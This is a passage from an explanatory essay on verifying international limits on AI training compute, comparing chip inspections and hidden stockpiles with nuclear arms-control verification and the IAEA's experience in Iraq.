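Unlike warheads, many chips also belong to private companies, so governments would have to inspect, and sometimes move, the property of many companies that had broken no law. Scher and colleagues note that the American government might have to compensate owners if it took their chips. Military and intelligence agencies have large computer centres too and may not want foreign inspectors there. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, which would make the agreement easier to accept but could give a cheating government a place to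 hide chips.

### Old chips and falling requirements

A stored warhead can remain useful for decades if it is maintained, and its plutonium lasts far longer. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. If a company stores H100s while its competitors install newer models, the stored chips soon cost more to run than they are worth. If inspectors monitored all new production, a hidden stock could not grow or replace its losses. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the search for hidden chips would then matter mainly at the start of the agreement. By contrast, errors in the accounts of old plutonium do not shrink with age.

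But the amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability has also been falling, by a factor of about three each year, as researchers find better methods. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 and would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. If this rate continued, a hidden stock of 10,000 chips could do after three years what would take 270,000 of them today:

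10,000 × 3³ = 270,000

The stored chips would be slower than new ones, but better methods would still let them produce more capable models over time. Which effect matters more depends on the purpose of the cap. If two governments mainly want to stop each other from getting ahead, old chips become less of a threat over time, because the leader will have newer chips and the same methods. If they want to prevent anyone from building a model that is dangerous in itself, the old chips become more of a threat each year until they fail.

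It also means that a threshold cannot stay fixed. A hidden stock of 1,000 chips might be too small to matter when the agreement begins but large enough to matter a few years later. Partly for this reason, the draft agreement would restrict research into better training methods. Verifying that restriction would be at least as hard as verifying the chips, since much of the research needs only people and ordinary computers.

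Hidden warheads also matter more after deep cuts, but only because the permitted arsenals are smaller. A hidden stock of chips would become more important even if the permitted stock stayed the same.

### What the nuclear record supports

Baker's comparison is the most detailed attempt to apply nuclear verification to AI chips, and its conclusion is "qualified optimism". He finds that the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement had no known major failure. He argues that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those inspectors have already managed. That preparation includes secure ways to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and a limited initial inspection system that governments could later extend.

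His successful examples are inspections of missiles and bombers, safeguards on civilian nuclear material and the detection of nuclear tests. None involved counting stored warheads. They support the idea that inspectors could keep track of declared chips, since civilian nuclear material is also kept in storage and partly owned by companies. They are weaker evidence of how a rival power would behave if asked to open every military storeroom.

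Later work is also less confident about undeclared chips. Baker outlined a system with at least five layers of defence against a large secret stock and tentatively considered it highly reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of any such system to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. They disagree with Baker partly about scale. He assumed a violation would take at least 10,000 chips running for a year, and a smaller requirement would weaken several of his layers.

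The failure he describes in most detail shows the risk of counting only installed chips. For two decades, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in countries without nuclear weapons concentrated on sites that the governments had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones they were visiting, and the agency learned of it only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Negotiators had assumed, among other things, that intelligence agencies would find any secret plant. A cap that applied only to declared data centres would rest on a similar assumption, that intelligence agencies would find any secret warehouse of chips.

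Governments strengthened the agency's powers afterwards, but many of the changes needed each country's consent, and some countries took years to give it or never did. Baker therefore recommends that a limited first agreement include the authority to extend inspections later. For a compute cap, that could mean starting with large data centres while requiring manufacturers to record every chip from the first day. If governments later decided to count stored chips, they would have a total to start from. If the records also started later, the chips sold in the meantime would add to the millions that already need tracing.
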